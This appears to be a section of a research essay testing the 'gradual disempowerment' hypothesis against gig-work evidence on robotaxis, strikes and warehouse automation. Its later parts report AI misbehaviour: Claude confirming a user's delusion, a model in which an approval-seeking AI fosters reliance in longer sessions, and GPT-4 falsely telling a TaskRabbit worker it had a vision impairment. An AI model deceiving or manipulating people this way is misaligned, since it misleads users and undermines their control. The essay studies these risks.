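Strikes put pressure on platforms because platforms need people to drive and deliver. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this leverage once employers can use AI instead of workers, and ride-hailing is an early test of that prediction.

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened its driverless service to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state regulator data to show that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California that month, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, on a Russian technology site, reports an estimate by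 the data firm YipitData that robotaxis account for 15 per cent of spending on rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 per cent in Phoenix.

At that share, a large strike would still leave many passengers stranded. Suppose a city has 100 rides an hour and 40 per cent of its human drivers stop work. Suppose also that the robotaxis can carry half as many passengers again at short notice:

| Robotaxis' normal share of rides | Rides lost to the strike | Extra rides by robotaxi | Passengers without a ride |
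|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 34 | 7.5 | 26.5 |
| 30% | 28 | 15 | 13 |
| 45% | 22 | 22.5 | 0 |

In this example, the strike no longer inconveniences passengers, even though people still do more than half of the driving. The example may assume too many spare cars. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California between July and September were driven without a passenger, but some of those miles were on the way to pick someone up.

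The effect of a strike also depends on who runs the robotaxis. If Uber offers them in its own app, it can use them to replace the striking drivers. If they belong to a competitor, Uber loses the fares and perhaps the customers, so the strike may hurt it more than it would have before robotaxis. But the drivers would be sending their passengers to the company that might replace them.

Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to data from the earnings app Gridwise described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). These data can't isolate Waymo's effect, because passenger demand and the number of drivers may also have changed. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a drivers' union in Atlanta also blames Waymo for falling pay.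 In July, drivers there rallied and circulated a petition for the government to regulate the cars, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026). They may have petitioned because they doubted that a strike would work, or they may have wanted to try both.

Robotaxis still need some human workers. Former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars, according to Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*. Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times from July to September, or about four times per 100 rides. If each case took five minutes, staff would spend about 147 hours a day, or 18 eight-hour shifts, supporting some 44,000 daily rides. The real team must be larger to cover busy periods. Such a small team could cause a lot of disruption by walking out, but Waymo could replace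 it much more easily than Uber could replace a city's drivers.

Drivers may even have helped to build the robotaxis that compete with them. The sociologist Casilli (2025), in *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence*, argues that drivers and couriers have long produced the data that companies use to train autonomous vehicles and delivery drones. In October 2025, Uber announced that it would pay American drivers for small tasks between trips, such as uploading photos to train AI models. Casilli does not show how much drivers' data contributed to any particular robotaxi. But if he is right, workers may help a company replace them as well as close the loopholes they exploit in its app.

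In warehouses, automation could weaken workers without Amazon or any other employer dismissing anyone. Amazon announced its millionth robot in July 2025, and that October the *New York Times* reported that the company's automation team hoped to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033. Amazon said the documents behind the report gave an incomplete picture of its plans. Because its turnover is high, Amazon could shrink a workforce quickly by not replacing people who leave, and the remaining workers would have no mass layoff to organise against. This is an inference from the turnover figures, and nobody appears to have studied whether it is happening.

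### Losses that hurt and help that pleases

Falling pay and sore shoulders give workers a reason to look for the cause. People who use AI for advice may have no such warning, because using it can be pleasant even when the advice misleads them.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had also written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They consider people disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Following advice does not in itself count as disempowerment, and neither does forgetting how to navigate by the stars because one has GPS.

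People's real values seldom appear in a chat, so the study mainly measured the potential for harm, using Claude to grade the conversations. The most common severe problem was a distorted picture of reality, which occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them. Moderate or severe problems of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those on software development.

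The researchers also examined over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. Those signs often included expressions of regret, which probably explains the low ratings. But users who had come to believe something false, and in some cases had acted on it, still gave above-average ratings, and most of them apparently did not know that anything had gone wrong.

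This supports the worry that people may fail to notice a loss that feels like help. The evidence is only moderately strong, because people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the raters would have judged a more cautious answer. The study also tested whether training a chatbot to please people would make the problem worse. A standard preference model, which predicts the answers people prefer, chose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

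Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models mathematically how reliance on advice could grow. Let ε be the share of decisions in which a person does what the adviser recommends. After each exchange it changes according to this rule:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the advice builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.10, δ is 0.05 and the person starts out fully independent, ε rises to 10 per cent after one exchange and 54 per cent after ten, and eventually levels off at 67 per cent. The tenth exchange adds about two percentage points, which a person could easily miss.

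Oberman then asks when an AI that earns approval for each answer would do best by making people rely on it, and finds that this depends on how long the relationship lasts. In his worked example, the AI never cultivates reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does so in sessions of 16. A company that tested it only in short sessions would miss this. Limiting the AI's influence from outside or regularly erasing its memory can help, but neither can undo the effects of advice that people have already followed. Oberman's model contains no data on real people, and it leaves out the common case in which someone learns from advice and then makes a different plan.

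The contrast with workers is only partial, because many drivers, in Oslo and in Cameron's research, did not mind being managed by an app. But a driver eventually gets a weekly total and can compare it with last month's, while someone who has taken a chatbot's advice on a marriage has no similar figure to check.

### What if the referee changes too?

Workers won most of their lasting gains with help from courts, legislatures and regulators independent of the platforms. The hypothesis predicts that such institutions will also come to rely on AI and have less reason to help. If so, the worker cases make people's prospects of keeping control over AI look better than they are.

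The cases contain a mild form of this pressure. In Colorado, controlling information seems to have helped ride-hailing companies politically until the drivers' union gathered its own data. But the state's legislators still needed people's votes, and the drivers' experience cannot show what legislators would do if they depended much less on citizens' work and taxes.

Jedlička thinks countries are likely to develop differently because their laws and institutions differ. The worker cases fit this view well. Spain made Glovo employ its couriers, while the UK Supreme Court held that Deliveroo's couriers had no legal right to union recognition. For people everywhere to lose influence permanently, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, every country would have to reach roughly the same outcome.

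But evidence from local services may make governments look more independent than they will be in other industries. When Deliveroo left Spain, people in Madrid still wanted meals delivered, and another company had to do that locally. A government that restricts AI in software or finance could lose the whole business to another country. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition of this kind to push states towards using more AI. Evidence from ride-hailing and food delivery can't show whether that competition would overwhelm labour laws, because neither service can be provided from abroad.

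*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to restore it. Drivers in Washington State who claim back pay after a wrongful deactivation still have such a way, and so do couriers who can persuade a city to change a tipping rule. Even the strikers at Trendyol in Turkey, who risked dismissal and had little legal protection, won a raise. By this standard, these workers' loss of influence was not permanent, because they could recover part of it.

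### Is the controller the owner or the machine?

Many people who study algorithmic management would reject the comparison with AI taking control. openDemocracy's *Cyberboss* presents similar research on logistics and the gig economy as evidence of class struggle. On this view, software gives employers a new way to control workers, and the remedy is to change who owns it or what owners may do with it. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised a related objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects AIs in different countries and companies to keep one another in check, and sees no real argument that they would collude against people.

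The worker cases fit the class-struggle reading closely. People at the companies chose what drivers could see, whether to ease the pace in warehouses and when to cap couriers' fees. They did not know everything that happened on their platforms, but none of the studies describes a company that wanted to change its software's priorities and could not.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Cowen has misunderstood the argument, which does not require AIs to disobey, rebel or collude. He thinks Cowen assumes that people will control AIs because they own them. Mowshowitz expects competition to push owners to let AIs act on their own, because an owner who insists on approving each decision will be slower than a competitor who doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that AI need not scheme deliberately, because companies, states and individuals already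 have reasons to hand over more control.

This reply answers the objection that the hypothesis needs a scheming machine, but it assumes that competition is strong enough to leave owners little choice. The worker studies offer one small test of that assumption. In New York, some rivals of Uber Eats and DoorDash did not change their tipping screens and were still operating when the city compared the apps, so companies had some choice, at least in that market. This counts only slightly against the reply, because competition over who has the more capable AI could be much fiercer than competition over a tipping screen.

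Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a definition that helps to separate the two readings. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Someone can therefore lose control without an AI gaining any, and the answer always depends on whose control is in question and at what level. They list four things that control requires:

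- the ability to set and change goals;
- a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting;
- enough possible responses to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- parts of the system whose goals do not conflict too much.

Chin and colleagues' definition shows how a driver who wants to earn £150 in a day has lost control, though they do not use this example. The driver can still set the goal, but dynamic pay makes it harder to observe what affects earnings, and a driver who can only accept, refuse or log off has few ways to respond. Uber's goals also differ from the driver's. Uber gained flexibility in setting both fares and pay, so control moved from one group of people to another. Gradual disempowerment would eventually leave both groups without control, which no worker study has observed.

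In a few cases, an AI has directed people more independently. In a test described in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The model was not acting alone, because a researcher operated the website on its behalf. But the worker did not know that the instructions came from a machine, whereas drivers and couriers nearly always know this. The Minecraft players who tolerated low pay in the experiment by Dong and colleagues also knew that an AI was setting it.

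Researchers set up both situations and could stop them at any time, so these cases are better evidence that people will follow an AI's instructions than that its owners cannot take the job back from it. To test the claim about owners, researchers would have to study companies that tried to return decisions from software to human managers, and find out whether competition forced them to go back to the software.
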